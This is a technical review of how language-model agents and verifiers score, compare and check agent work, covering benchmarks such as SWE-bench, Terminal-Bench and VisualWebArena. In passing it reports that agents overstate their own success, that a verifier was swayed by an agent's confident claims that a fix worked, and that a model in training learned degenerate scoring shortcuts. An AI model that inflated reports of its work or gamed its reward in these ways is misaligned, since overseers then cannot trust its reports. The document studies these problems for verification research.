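U_solver = −(1/n) Σᵢ log π(ŷᵢ | xᵢ)

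U_verifier = −(1/n) Σᵢ log π(ŷᵢ* | xᵢ)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, xᵢ is the question, ŷᵢ is the single sample and ŷᵢ* is the selected answer. Sun and colleagues treat lower uncertainty as higher capability, so a positive gap U_solver − U_verifier means that selection helps. They found that the gap stayed positive while they repeatedly trained models on answers those models had selected. But their selection rule drops answers with low self-ratings and then picks the one with the highest length-adjusted probability. A rule that prefers probable answers will tend to lower the uncertainty whether or not those answers are correct, so part of the gap comes from how they defined it.

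### Turning a judgement into a number

The simplest self-score is a prompted rating. In *Tree of Thoughts*, GPT-4 solved Game of 24 one equation at a time. After each step it rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The prompt encouraged it to try a few combinations and to use common sense, for example that 1, 2 and 3 are too small. In symbols, the value of a state s is a sample from the model,

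V(s) ~ p(v | s)

and Yao and colleagues took three samples per state. The search kept the five best states after each step. For writing tasks, where an absolute rating is harder to give, the model compared all the candidates in a set S and voted for one, s*:

V(s) = 1 if s = s*, and 0 otherwise, with s* ~ p(s* | S)

On 100 fairly hard games in May 2023, GPT-4 succeeded 4% of the time when it reasoned straight through to an answer. The tree search succeeded 74% of the time, or 45% if it kept only one state per step. Even with 100 separate attempts per game, straight-through reasoning solved only 49% of the games at least once. About 60% of the straight-through attempts could no longer succeed after their first equation, which helps explain why scoring early steps was useful.

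Self-checking did not help GPT-4 with Game of 24 in tests by Stechly and colleagues, but there it had to accept or reject complete answers. In the tree search, it only had to rank partial solutions, each with fewer numbers left than the original puzzle. The tree search results don't show how much of the gain came from the scores, because the search also changed how GPT-4 proposed steps, and the results include no version that branched in the same way but chose states at random.

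A second method reads the score from the model's token probabilities. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced a system called RAP, which asks after each step, "Is this reasoning step correct?" The reward is

r(s, a) = p("Yes" | s, a)

where a is the step taken from state s. This is much like P(True), but applied to one step instead of a finished answer. RAP can also use log p(a | s), the log probability with which the model proposed the step. As Wei and colleagues note in their survey, one LLaMA model proposed the steps, predicted the resulting states and supplied the rewards.

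Agreement among samples gives another score without asking the model to judge anything. When a RAP step poses a subquestion, the model answers it several times, and the confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer:

confidence = max over y of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

If seven of ten samples agree, the confidence is 0.7. The weakness is that a model can make the same mistake seven times.

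Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, combined a rating with agreement. Their system, LATS, uses Monte Carlo tree search and gives each new state the value

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

where LM(s) is the model's rating of the trajectory so far, SC(s) is higher when the model proposed the same action repeatedly, and λ sets the balance. LATS computes this value after the environment has responded. If the agent clicks a link, the model rates the page that actually opened instead of guessing what the click will do. RAP and *Tree of Thoughts* have no such information, because the model imagines the consequences of each step.

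On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, GPT-3.5 with LATS answered 63% correctly. Without the model's rating, accuracy fell to 37%, about the same as the 38% from simply trying up to 50 separate times. So the tree search helped little without the model's own ratings to guide it. Besides these ratings, every system received feedback from the environment on whether a submitted answer was correct, so the ratings determined where to search but not when to stop. In the programming experiments, LATS used the share of tests passed as its reward, and a language model wrote the tests.

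### Web agents that rated their own progress

The best-known test of self-scoring in a realistic environment is the 2024 best-first search by Koh and colleagues, which raised GPT-4o from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena. GPT-4o was both the agent and the scorer. It judged whether the agent had succeeded (1), was on the way to success (0.5) or had failed (0), and the value of a state was the mean of 20 sampled judgements:

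v = (1/20) Σᵢ vᵢ

The search also raised a Llama-3-70B agent from 7.6% to 16.7%, but GPT-4o did the scoring there too, so the larger relative gain came from a stronger model scoring a weaker model's work.

Koh and colleagues also compared value functions for the GPT-4o agent on 200 of the tasks:

| Source of the value | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5% |
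| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, mean of 20 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, mean of 5 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, mean of 20 | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success signal | 43.5% |

Self-scoring with 20 judgements gave about two thirds of the gain from the true success signal. That signal gives credit only for finished tasks, not for progress, so it is not an upper limit. LLaVA received only the current screenshot, so the comparison with it does not isolate the effect of the scorer's ability.

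The number of judgements made more difference than the choice of model. Koh and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise. Averaging also makes the scale finer, since one judgement has three possible values and the mean of 20 has 41. Fewer states then tie, which gives the search more information about which to try next.

*EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the average with a debate. Its agent used Monte Carlo tree search and stored written lessons from its mistakes. GPT-4o again played every role. One instance argued that the current state was promising, another argued that it was not, and a third gave the verdict. Compared with the mean of 20 judgements, the debate raised success from 25.2% to 28.7% on VisualWebArena's Reddit tasks, but by less than a percentage point on the classified-ads and shopping tasks. It helped most on hard tasks, where success rose from 19.9%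 to 23.6%, and slightly lowered success on easy ones, where the debaters sometimes raised problems that didn't exist. It also used about a third more tokens on the Reddit and shopping tasks.

### Comparing candidates instead of grading them

Ties are a common problem when a model grades its own finished work, partly because models tend to be overconfident. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem with 16 candidate solutions, four of them correct. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote all 16, then gave 12 of them the maximum score of 10. The solution it selected was too slow to pass. When it compared the solutions in pairs, it chose a faster, correct one.

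Their method asks the model to rate both solutions in a pair from 1 to 10. The final score for solution i is a weighted win rate,

μᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, ε)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two ratings, vᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and ε is a small minimum weight. A clear win therefore counts for more than a narrow one. The system first compares every solution with a few others, then spends its remaining comparisons on solutions with similar scores.

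Singh and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both agent and judge. The model wrote eight patches per issue. Submitting the first patch resolved 26.3% of issues, scoring each patch separately and choosing the best resolved 28.3%, and choosing by comparing patches resolved 33.3%. The judge saw only the issue and the patches, without test results or access to the repository. This is among the clearest evidence that a model can choose usefully among its own attempts at a realistic task. Comparison also did better when both methods used 64 model calls per problem. Qwen3-4B-Instruct then averaged about 45% on programming benchmarks with comparisons and 33% with separate scores.

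### Expected scores over token probabilities

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) developed the most complete version of this approach in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Their judge also reads two trajectories at a time and scores each. Just before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. A standard judge keeps only the most likely score, but this method averages all of them, weighted by probability.

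Suppose a judge on a five-point scale gives patch A a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives patch B 90% and 10%. A standard judge gives both patches a 5. The expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9, so B wins. The full formula also averages over repeated evaluations and separate criteria:

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g)

Here x is the task, τ is the trajectory, C is the number of criteria, and K is the number of repetitions. The last sum runs over G score levels, where p(v_g | x, c, τ) is the probability of level v_g under criterion c, and φ(v_g) is that level's numerical value.

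Kwok and colleagues measured each part's pairwise accuracy on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a successful trajectory scores higher than a failed one at the same task.

- Increasing the number of score levels from 1 to 20 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- Increasing the number of evaluations from 1 to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Most of the gain came early, because repetition removes random variation but not a consistent bias.
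- Splitting the judgement into three criteria raised it to 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. The criteria were whether the trajectory met the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure.

Each pair came from a single task, but the trajectories came from several agent systems. Some of the accuracy may therefore reflect which system was stronger, the problem Shi and Assunção found in trajectory predictors.

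Finer scores can break ties between trajectories, but they can also rank the wrong one higher. In one pair, both agents produced a faster database query, but only one had properly checked that the output was unchanged. Over 100 evaluations, a standard five-point judge scored the correct trajectory higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With expected scores on the same scale, the judge scored the correct trajectory higher 69 times and the wrong one higher 31 times. With expected scores on a 20-level scale, the split was 77 to 23.

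To choose among N candidates without comparing every pair, Kwok and colleagues rescale R to lie between 0 and 1 and turn each comparison into a probability that candidate i is better than candidate j:

P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

They then run a tournament:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which offsets any preference the judge has for one position.
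2. Select the k candidates with the highest average P as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. Submit the candidate with the highest average P over all its comparisons.

With 20 candidates and three pivots, this method takes at most 74 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. In a test with 20 attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, using three pivots gave a success rate of 66.2%, compared with 67.4% for comparing every pair and 52.6% for a single attempt. The tournament from *V1* reached at most 65.9%.

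The best-known results of the method come from one model judging others. On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 made five attempts per task and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them. Success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect choice would have given 92.1%, so the judge recovered 38% of the available gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among three attempts, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Success rose from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, which was 25% of the gain available from a perfect choice (84.4%). Always submitting the patch from Claude Opus 4.5 would have given 76.8%. These results support the claim that judging can be easier than producing, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a weaker model than GPT-5.5 and its choices still succeeded more often than GPT-5.5's average attempt. They don't show that GPT-5.5 could have judged its own work equally well.

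The experiment closest to self-scoring used a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent on TauBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. At each step the agent proposed several actions and the verifier chose one. Success rose from 48.7% with one proposal to 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine. The results table does not list the verifier model, but if it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, as in the main coding experiments, the same model proposed and scored the actions.

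Many of the strongest agents cannot use the method on themselves directly, because the public interfaces to models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't provide token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues found a partial solution in which GPT-5.5 writes an analysis of the two trajectories and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads it and supplies the probabilities. With one evaluation, pairwise accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. With 16 evaluations, the difference shrank to about two points, so a model without accessible probabilities can make up much of the loss by scoring repeatedly.

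The method also gives a score at every step, which Kwok and colleagues propose as a measure of progress. On Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation between step number and score was 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones, so the score usually rose in failed runs too. A search that treated a rising score as a sign of success would often be wrong.

### Training a model to judge itself

All the methods so far use models as they are. Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to compare them. For each problem it wrote four solutions and made four judgements, and tests determined which solutions were correct. The reward for judging a pair was

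r = ½ Σᵢ 1[|vᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ 0.2] · (1 − |vᵢ − yᵢ|)

where vᵢ is the model's score for solution i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. The condition in brackets means that only confident, correct judgements earn anything. Without it, the model learned to score everything near 0.5. If pairs of two wrong solutions counted, it could learn to write empty programs, which are easy to judge, so Singh and colleagues left those pairs out.

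The trained model solved 53.9% of problems on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, when it used comparisons to select from 16 solutions. A version trained to grade solutions one at a time solved 47.4%. Training on comparisons also improved the model's first attempts, by 8.7 points on CodeContests relative to training on solutions alone. The resulting model can judge its work without running tests, but it learned to do this on problems that came with tests.

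For web search, where such tests rarely exist, a stronger model can supply the labels. Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. They found that nearly 45% of the search results in an earlier agent of this kind were irrelevant. Their agent marks each result as useful or not before relying on it. During training, GPT-5 saw the correct answer and marked the same results, and the agent earned more reward when its marks agreed with GPT-5's and its final answer was right. After training, the agent filters results without GPT-5. They report consistent gains on questions that need several steps, from only 5,000 training examples.

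Yu and colleagues trained an agent on its own searches. They turned 35 tree searches into continuous records that included the value estimates, dead ends and returns to earlier states, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. The resulting agent explored, rated its position and backtracked without a separate search program. It completed 27.8% of the classified-ads tasks, up from 22.2% before training. The full search completed 32.1% but used almost three times as many tokens. The trained agent succeeded on 80% of the tasks it had trained on, but only 18.6% of the rest.

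## The case for combining tests with learned verifiers

Tests make different kinds of mistakes from models that read code. A test suite can miss part of a bug, and then every patch that passes looks equally good. A model reading the same patches may identify one that handles the untested case, but it can be misled by a confident explanation from the agent, which has no effect on a test. Supporters of combining the two argue that each catches some of the other's errors, so together they choose better patches than either does alone.

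The argument depends on how much the two checks' errors overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that half the candidate patches for the Django bug are correct, and that a test suite and a trained verifier each accept 90% of the correct patches and 30% of the wrong ones. Using either check alone, 75% of the accepted patches are correct. If their errors are independent, 81% of the correct patches and 9% of the wrong ones pass both checks, so 90% of the patches that pass both are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, adding the second check leaves the figure at 75%.

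### The R2E-Gym experiment

The main evidence comes from *R2E-Gym*, in which Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair software. They sampled 26 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt succeeded 34.4% of the time, and at least one of the 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4% of the issues.

They built two verifiers to choose among the attempts. The execution-based one runs two sets of tests. A testing agent, also a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, explores the repository and writes a script of ten tests for the reported bug. The repository's existing tests, here called regression tests, check that a patch has not broken anything else. Patch k receives the score

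s_EB(k) = T(k) if R(k) = max over j of R(j), and 0 otherwise

where R(k) is its result on the regression tests and T(k) is the number of new tests it passes. A patch that does worse than another on the regression tests therefore scores zero, however many new tests it passes.

The execution-free verifier is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Jain and colleagues trained on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. It takes the issue, the trajectory and the patch as input. Its score s_EF(k) is the relative probability that it answers YES, as in Shum and colleagues' verifier.

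The combined score is

s_H(k) = s_EF(k) + s_EB(k) if s_EF(k) is among the top n, and −∞ otherwise

The trained verifier first removes the patches it rates lowest. The number of tests passed then determines the ranking of the rest, because each additional test passed adds a whole point, while the trained verifier's score, s_EF, lies between 0 and 1. That score breaks ties. In practice, the regression comparison comes after the top-n filter, so it covers only the remaining patches. The following invented example has five patches and n = 4.

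| Patch | Trained verifier's score | Regression tests | New tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | all pass | 7 | 7.92 |
| B | 0.88 | one fails | 9 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.81 | all pass | 8 | 8.81 |
| D | 0.65 | all pass | 8 | 8.65 |
| E | 0.30 | all pass | 9 | excluded |

The tests alone would choose E and the trained verifier alone would choose A, but the combination chooses C.

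Jain and colleagues compared the full combination with its parts and with several variants:

| Method of choosing among 26 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained verifier alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Trained verifier with regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Combination using tests from Agentless, an earlier system | 48.8% |
| Combination without the top-n filter | 49.8% |
| Full combination | 51.0% |

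With more attempts, each verifier alone soon levelled off at around 43%, while the combination kept improving. Compared with a single attempt, choosing by the tests gained 9.3 points, choosing by the trained verifier gained 8.4, and choosing by both gained 16.6. The combined gain is almost the sum of the other two, as one would expect if the verifiers make largely different mistakes. It is just over half of the 30 points that a perfect choice among the attempts would have gained.

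Regression tests accounted for more than half of the gain from adding execution to the trained verifier. People wrote those tests before the agent saw the bug report, which makes the signal more independent. The generated tests added another 3.6 points. The smaller differences in the table are less certain. For instance, the top-n filter added 1.2 points, or six issues out of 500, on one set of attempts.

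### Why tests and trained verifiers stall

Jain and colleagues also looked at why neither verifier did better alone. For the tests, they measured how often a generated test separates correct patches from wrong ones:

D(t) = 1 if max over wrong p of Pass(p, t) ≠ max over correct p of Pass(p, t), and 0 otherwise

Here Pass(p, t) is 1 if patch p passes test t and 0 if it fails. A test separates correct patches from wrong ones if at least one correct patch passes it and no wrong patch does, or if at least one wrong patch passes it and no correct patch does. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests met this condition. Many of the others either passed on the unrepaired code, and so had not reproduced the bug, or failed on the correct patch, mostly because of errors in the tests. The measure is strict, since a test that rejects nineteen wrong patches but passes the twentieth doesn't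 count, but that twentieth patch can tie with a correct patch for first place.

Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if a wrong patch passes it and no correct patch does. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the generated tests for a small share of issues. A single toxic test can put a wrong patch first, like patch E in the example. The top-n filter removes such a patch if the trained verifier scores it low enough.

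The trained verifier has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It gives almost every patch a different score, so ties are rare, but the score depends heavily on things other than the patch. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the final patch, its best-of-26 success rate was 37.6%, compared with 42.8% for the original. They concluded that the verifier relies on the agent's commentary. In one failed attempt at an issue in the mathematics library SymPy, the verifier output YES, and its attention was highest on the agent's claims that the fix worked and handled the edge cases.

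The commentary matters less than the drop to 37.6% suggests, because the patch-only version also left out the agent's commands and their output, including any test results. Another version, which apparently kept the commands and output but removed the agent's thoughts, reached 41.4%. If that is what it contained, most of the drop came from removing the commands and output, which are legitimate evidence. A trained verifier that reads them already combines execution with judgement to some extent, though it sees only the tests the agent chose to run.

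### Stronger trained verifiers

Later in 2025, better training changed the relative strength of tests and learned verifiers. Shum and colleagues compared their verifier, SWE-RM, with earlier methods for choosing among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. DeepSWE, a 2025 coding agent, came with a trained verifier and a test-based one that extended R2E-Gym's. The table gives success rates with three models as the agent.

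| Method | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym, trained verifier | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, trained verifier | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM, trained verifier | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeded on 67.0% of single attempts, so three of the four older methods did worse than no selection. SWE-RM gained 7.6 points without running any code, while the best set of generated tests gained 0.6. The plateau of around 43% in R2E-Gym was therefore a limit of those verifiers, not of trained verifiers in general.

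A longer context limit and more training data help explain the improvement. Earlier trained verifiers mostly read at most 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the trajectories fitted within that limit. When Shum and colleagues raised it to 256,000, every trajectory fitted and best-of-32 success rose from 67.4% to 74.4%. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes chose worse patches as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong patch with a mistakenly high score. Those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving with more attempts. R2E-Gym's verifier was trained on 5,700, close to the lower figure.

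Shum and colleagues did not add tests to SWE-RM when choosing among attempts, so their results leave open how much tests would still contribute. They did combine the two signals in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high rewards. The reward was

r = s + 1 if the patch passes the tests
r = s − 0.5 if the attempt is unfinished
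r = s otherwise

where s is SWE-RM's score. As in R2E-Gym, the tests take priority. A failed attempt can never earn more than 1 and a successful one never earns less, so s only ranks attempts within each group.

A model trained on a reward combining test results with SWE-RM's score solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt each, compared with 51.8% for a model trained on test results alone. Training on SWE-RM's score alone brought faster progress at first but a weaker final result. On four other benchmarks, the combined reward beat the better single signal by 1.2 to 2.4 points. Results depended heavily on the trained verifier's quality. Training on a badly calibrated verifier alone left the model at 15.0% on Terminal Bench, compared with 32.5% for the combined reward.

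### Predicting test results

Running tests requires a working copy of each project with all its dependencies, which can be hard to build. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the information tests provide without running them. They trained Qwen models on the results of real test runs to predict test results. Given a patch and the contents of the tests, the model reasons through the code, writes a test report and then gives a verdict of 1 or 0. In a comparison using a small training set, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

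In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter agent made eight attempts, the model gave three verdicts on each, and the attempt with the highest average was submitted. Success rose from 55.0% to 68.2%. Choosing among the same attempts, the trained verifier from R2E-Gym reached 59.4%, and one from OpenHands, another coding agent, reached 59.6%.

This comparison is unfair to the older verifiers because the predicting model's prompt includes the benchmark's own tests and the reference patch, which is the fix that the project's developers wrote. Someone repairing a new bug has neither, so the 68.2% has the same problem as the coverage figures that Brown and colleagues obtained with hidden tests. Even with the reference patch in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter version classified patches correctly only 75.4% of the time, and a 72-billion-parameter version 77.0%. The reported precision and recall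 imply that the smaller model accepted about 27% of wrong patches.

Sun, Song and colleagues also compared an agent's performance with real and predicted command output. MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of issues when its commands ran and 60.2% when their best model, again with the reference patch in its prompt, predicted the results. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, found a similar difference without using predicted output. The newer MiniMax-M2.5 solved 80.2% when it could run code and 69.5% when it could only read and edit. It could therefore solve most issues without running code, but execution still supplied information that these models could not work out for themselves.

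### The remaining gap to coverage

Ludwig and colleagues also tested how well publicly available trained verifiers select from a large pool of attempts. They sampled 32 attempts per issue from agents of three sizes and used four verifiers to choose among them: one from OpenHands, the R2E-Gym verifier, and two sizes of the newer SWE-Lego verifier.

| Agent | Single attempt | Best of 32, worst to best verifier | Coverage |
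|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Hero-7B | 50.0% | 52.9% to 57.9% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Hero-14B | 57.4% | 60.6% to 62.6% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 60.1% | 63.8% to 64.6% | 79.8% |

For the 32-billion-parameter agent, the best verifier recovered 4.5 of a possible 19.7 points, or 23%. The gap to coverage widened with more attempts. A larger verifier did not reliably help, since the 8-billion-parameter version of SWE-Lego did slightly better than the 30-billion one on this agent's attempts. The ranking of the verifiers also changed between agents.

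The comparison includes neither SWE-RM nor any combination with tests, so it shows how much room there is for improvement but not whether adding tests would achieve it. *SWE-World* reports that DeepSWE, which combined its two verifiers, rose from 42.2% with one attempt to 59.0% with 16. That is a larger gain than any in the table, but DeepSWE's single attempts were also weaker. Stronger agents run more tests of their own before submitting, so further tests of the same kind may also miss the wrong patches that remain.

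### Checks designed for each task

In R2E-Gym, the trained verifier and the tests work separately until the final sum. A newer design has a language model decide what needs checking, and then has software carry out the checks on the agent's finished work. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, described a detailed version. It verifies a run in five steps:

1. A model rewrites the run as a graph of claims, each of which can be true or false. Claims about what happened link to the recorded tool call and its output, and not to the agent's summary.
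2. Another model instance turns the task into a list of required checks. It sees the task statement and basic data about the starting state, but nothing of the run, so the agent can't lower the standard by redefining the goal.
3. A critic looks for faults in the list. It tries to describe a result that would pass every check and still fail the task, or a correct result that would fail a check. The list then goes back for repair.
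4. For each check, one instance proposes a procedure, such as running a test or inspecting a file. A second instance carries it out in the workspace the agent delivered, and a third reviews whether the evidence is sufficient.
5. Ordinary code, not a language model, turns the reviewed evidence into a verdict.

The system distinguishes between evidence from the record of the run and evidence from the delivered workspace. If a check requires the workspace, a line in the agent's log saying that the tests passed cannot settle it. The final verdict takes one of five values, from best to worst:

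| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check holds, on conclusive evidence that comes at least partly from the workspace |
| Supported | Every check holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Every check that could run holds, but at least one could not run |
| Unverified | A check broke down, or all the evidence comes from the record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the result violates a requirement |

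An "unverified" verdict is a form of abstention. It ranks above "refuted" because failing to confirm a result is not evidence against it. The system chooses among runs by comparing their verdicts first, then breaks ties with a finer count of the checks.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested their system on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five recorded runs per task. They reconstructed each run's workspace by repeating its commands in the official environment. All five runs had passed on 50 tasks and none had passed on three, so the choice of run could affect the result on only the other 36. They compared their system with LLM-as-a-Verifier, Kwok and colleagues' method for scoring pairs of transcripts.

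| Method | Verifier model | 36 mixed tasks | All 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript scoring, written scores | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| Transcript scoring, token probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
| Checks on the workspace | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |
| Perfect choice | n/a | 36 | 86 |

With the same model, the checks gained six tasks over the transcript scores, partly because those scores were bunched together. In the mixed tasks, 139 of the 180 runs scored between 0.45 and 0.55, so small differences decided many of the choices. But GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't expose its token probabilities, which are central to Kwok and colleagues' method. The checks' lead falls to about two tasks against that method's best published setting.

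The scoring rule could account for that lead. A task counts as a success if any passing run is among those ranked first, so a tie between a passing and a failing run counts as a full success. A real system would have to submit one of them. If four of the 30 successes were two-way ties of this kind, choosing at random would bring the expected number down to 28. Transcript scores take many more values than five verdicts and a count of checks, so they probably produce fewer ties. The result is promising evidence that checking the workspace helps, but it doesn't show a clear advantage over the best transcript scoring.

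The six failures show where the method still depends on a model's judgement:

- In two tasks, the system verified a failing run because the checks took the agent's own output as the standard. One task was to recover a damaged database, and the checks compared the result with the database that the agent had repaired.
- In two, it rejected the only passing run by reading a requirement too literally. One program imported Python's standard "sys" module when the task named only three permitted libraries.
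- In two, the decisive checks could not run. One of them needed an image-segmentation model that the sandbox could not support.

In a small follow-up on selected tasks, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, corrected some errors of other kinds. One task was to find the fifth-closest document to a query. Luna had verified a wrong answer by relying on the agent's recorded ranking, whereas Terra limited its verdict to what it could confirm and returned "partial". Both models still accepted the faulty database and rejected the program that imported "sys".

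The same system can check claims while the agent is still running. The agent submits them and receives counterexamples when a check refutes one. With GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and verifier, this raised the number of tasks solved from 63 to 73 out of 87 on Terminal-Bench, and from 37 to 45 out of 50 on CyberGym, where the agent must find an input that crashes a vulnerable program. On 12 public problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, the number solved rose from 8 to 11. On one of these problems, the agent's first answer was wrong by only about e^(−34.6), too little to detect numerically, and the verifier refuted it by analysis. The agent ran only once per task with the verifier and once without it. The verifier also made runs take about ten times as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra work, but on CyberGym both versions had the same two-hour limit.

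### Verifiers that inspect a graphical interface

When an agent operates a computer through its screen, the recorded trajectory consists mainly of screenshots, which often omit the evidence needed to judge whether the task succeeded. A screenshot may show that the agent pressed "save" but not whether the file has the right contents. Benchmarks solve this with a hand-written checking script for each task, but writing these scripts for new tasks is impractical.

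In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier called VAGEN that starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these don't show whether the agent succeeded, it checks earlier screenshots. If the result is still unclear, it examines the machine itself by running shell commands or Python code, or by operating the interface. If the agent had to order a book, for example, the verifier can open the order page and see whether the book is there. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and goal analysis, which reduces the influence of the kind of commentary that misled the trained verifier in R2E-Gym.

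With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and verifier, the agent completed 55.9% of desktop tasks on OSWorld-Verified, and the verifier judged 83.1% of runs correctly. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the agent completed 62.1% and the verifier was right on 93.1%. The verifier averaged 17.4 steps per desktop task, compared with the agent's 28.5. Cui and colleagues present these results as evidence that checking is easier than doing, but task completion and verdict accuracy are different measures. A verifier that approved every run by this agent would already be right 55.9% of the time on the desktop tasks. The actual verifier's 83.1% is well above that baseline, which shows a substantial ability to tell success from failure.

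Cui and colleagues describe two other systems that divide the work differently. In ProRe, one model plans what to look for and a second operates the interface to find it. ProRe then compares the findings with claims drawn from the trajectory. SmartSnap trains a single model to do the task and verify it, so that model can't serve as a separate verifier for other agents.

A verifier that inspects a live machine, unlike one that reads a transcript, can change what it is checking. A careless click might complete an unfinished order or overwrite a file. Restoring the machine after every check is slow, so when Cui and colleagues want several verdicts on the same run, they restrict the verifier to actions that only read information. This leaves the machine unchanged, so the verifier can inspect it again without a reset.

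## Can an agent tell whether its own attempt succeeded?

Inspecting a finished workspace takes time, access to the machine and often a second model. A search can instead ask the agent whether it succeeded, which takes very few resources and is possible on any task. Supporters of self-evaluation have built whole searches on the agent's answer, though advocates of external checks expect it to be unreliable. In experiments from 2026, agents nearly always overestimated their success. The results conflict on whether agents still scored their successful attempts higher than their failed ones, which matters more for choosing among attempts.

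### Coding agents that overrated their patches

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks that require changes averaging 107 lines across four files. Other agents built on the same model estimated each attempt's probability of success. Some made their estimate before the attempt, from the task description and the repository. Others read the trajectory when it was 25%, 50% or 75% complete, or reviewed the finished patch. In one version of the final review, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

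| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

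The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3.

Estimates made before the work ranked outcomes slightly better than those made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task required the agent to expose a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. The estimate made beforehand was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not find the exact name of the setting. The reviewer that saw the patch thought the logic looked sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

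Even if that difference is real, it doesn't help a search choose among attempts at the same task. An estimate made before any attempt is the same for every attempt, so it can only rank tasks. Estimates made afterwards could in principle rank attempts, but each model attempted each task only once in the experiment, so its AUROC doesn't measure whether they do.

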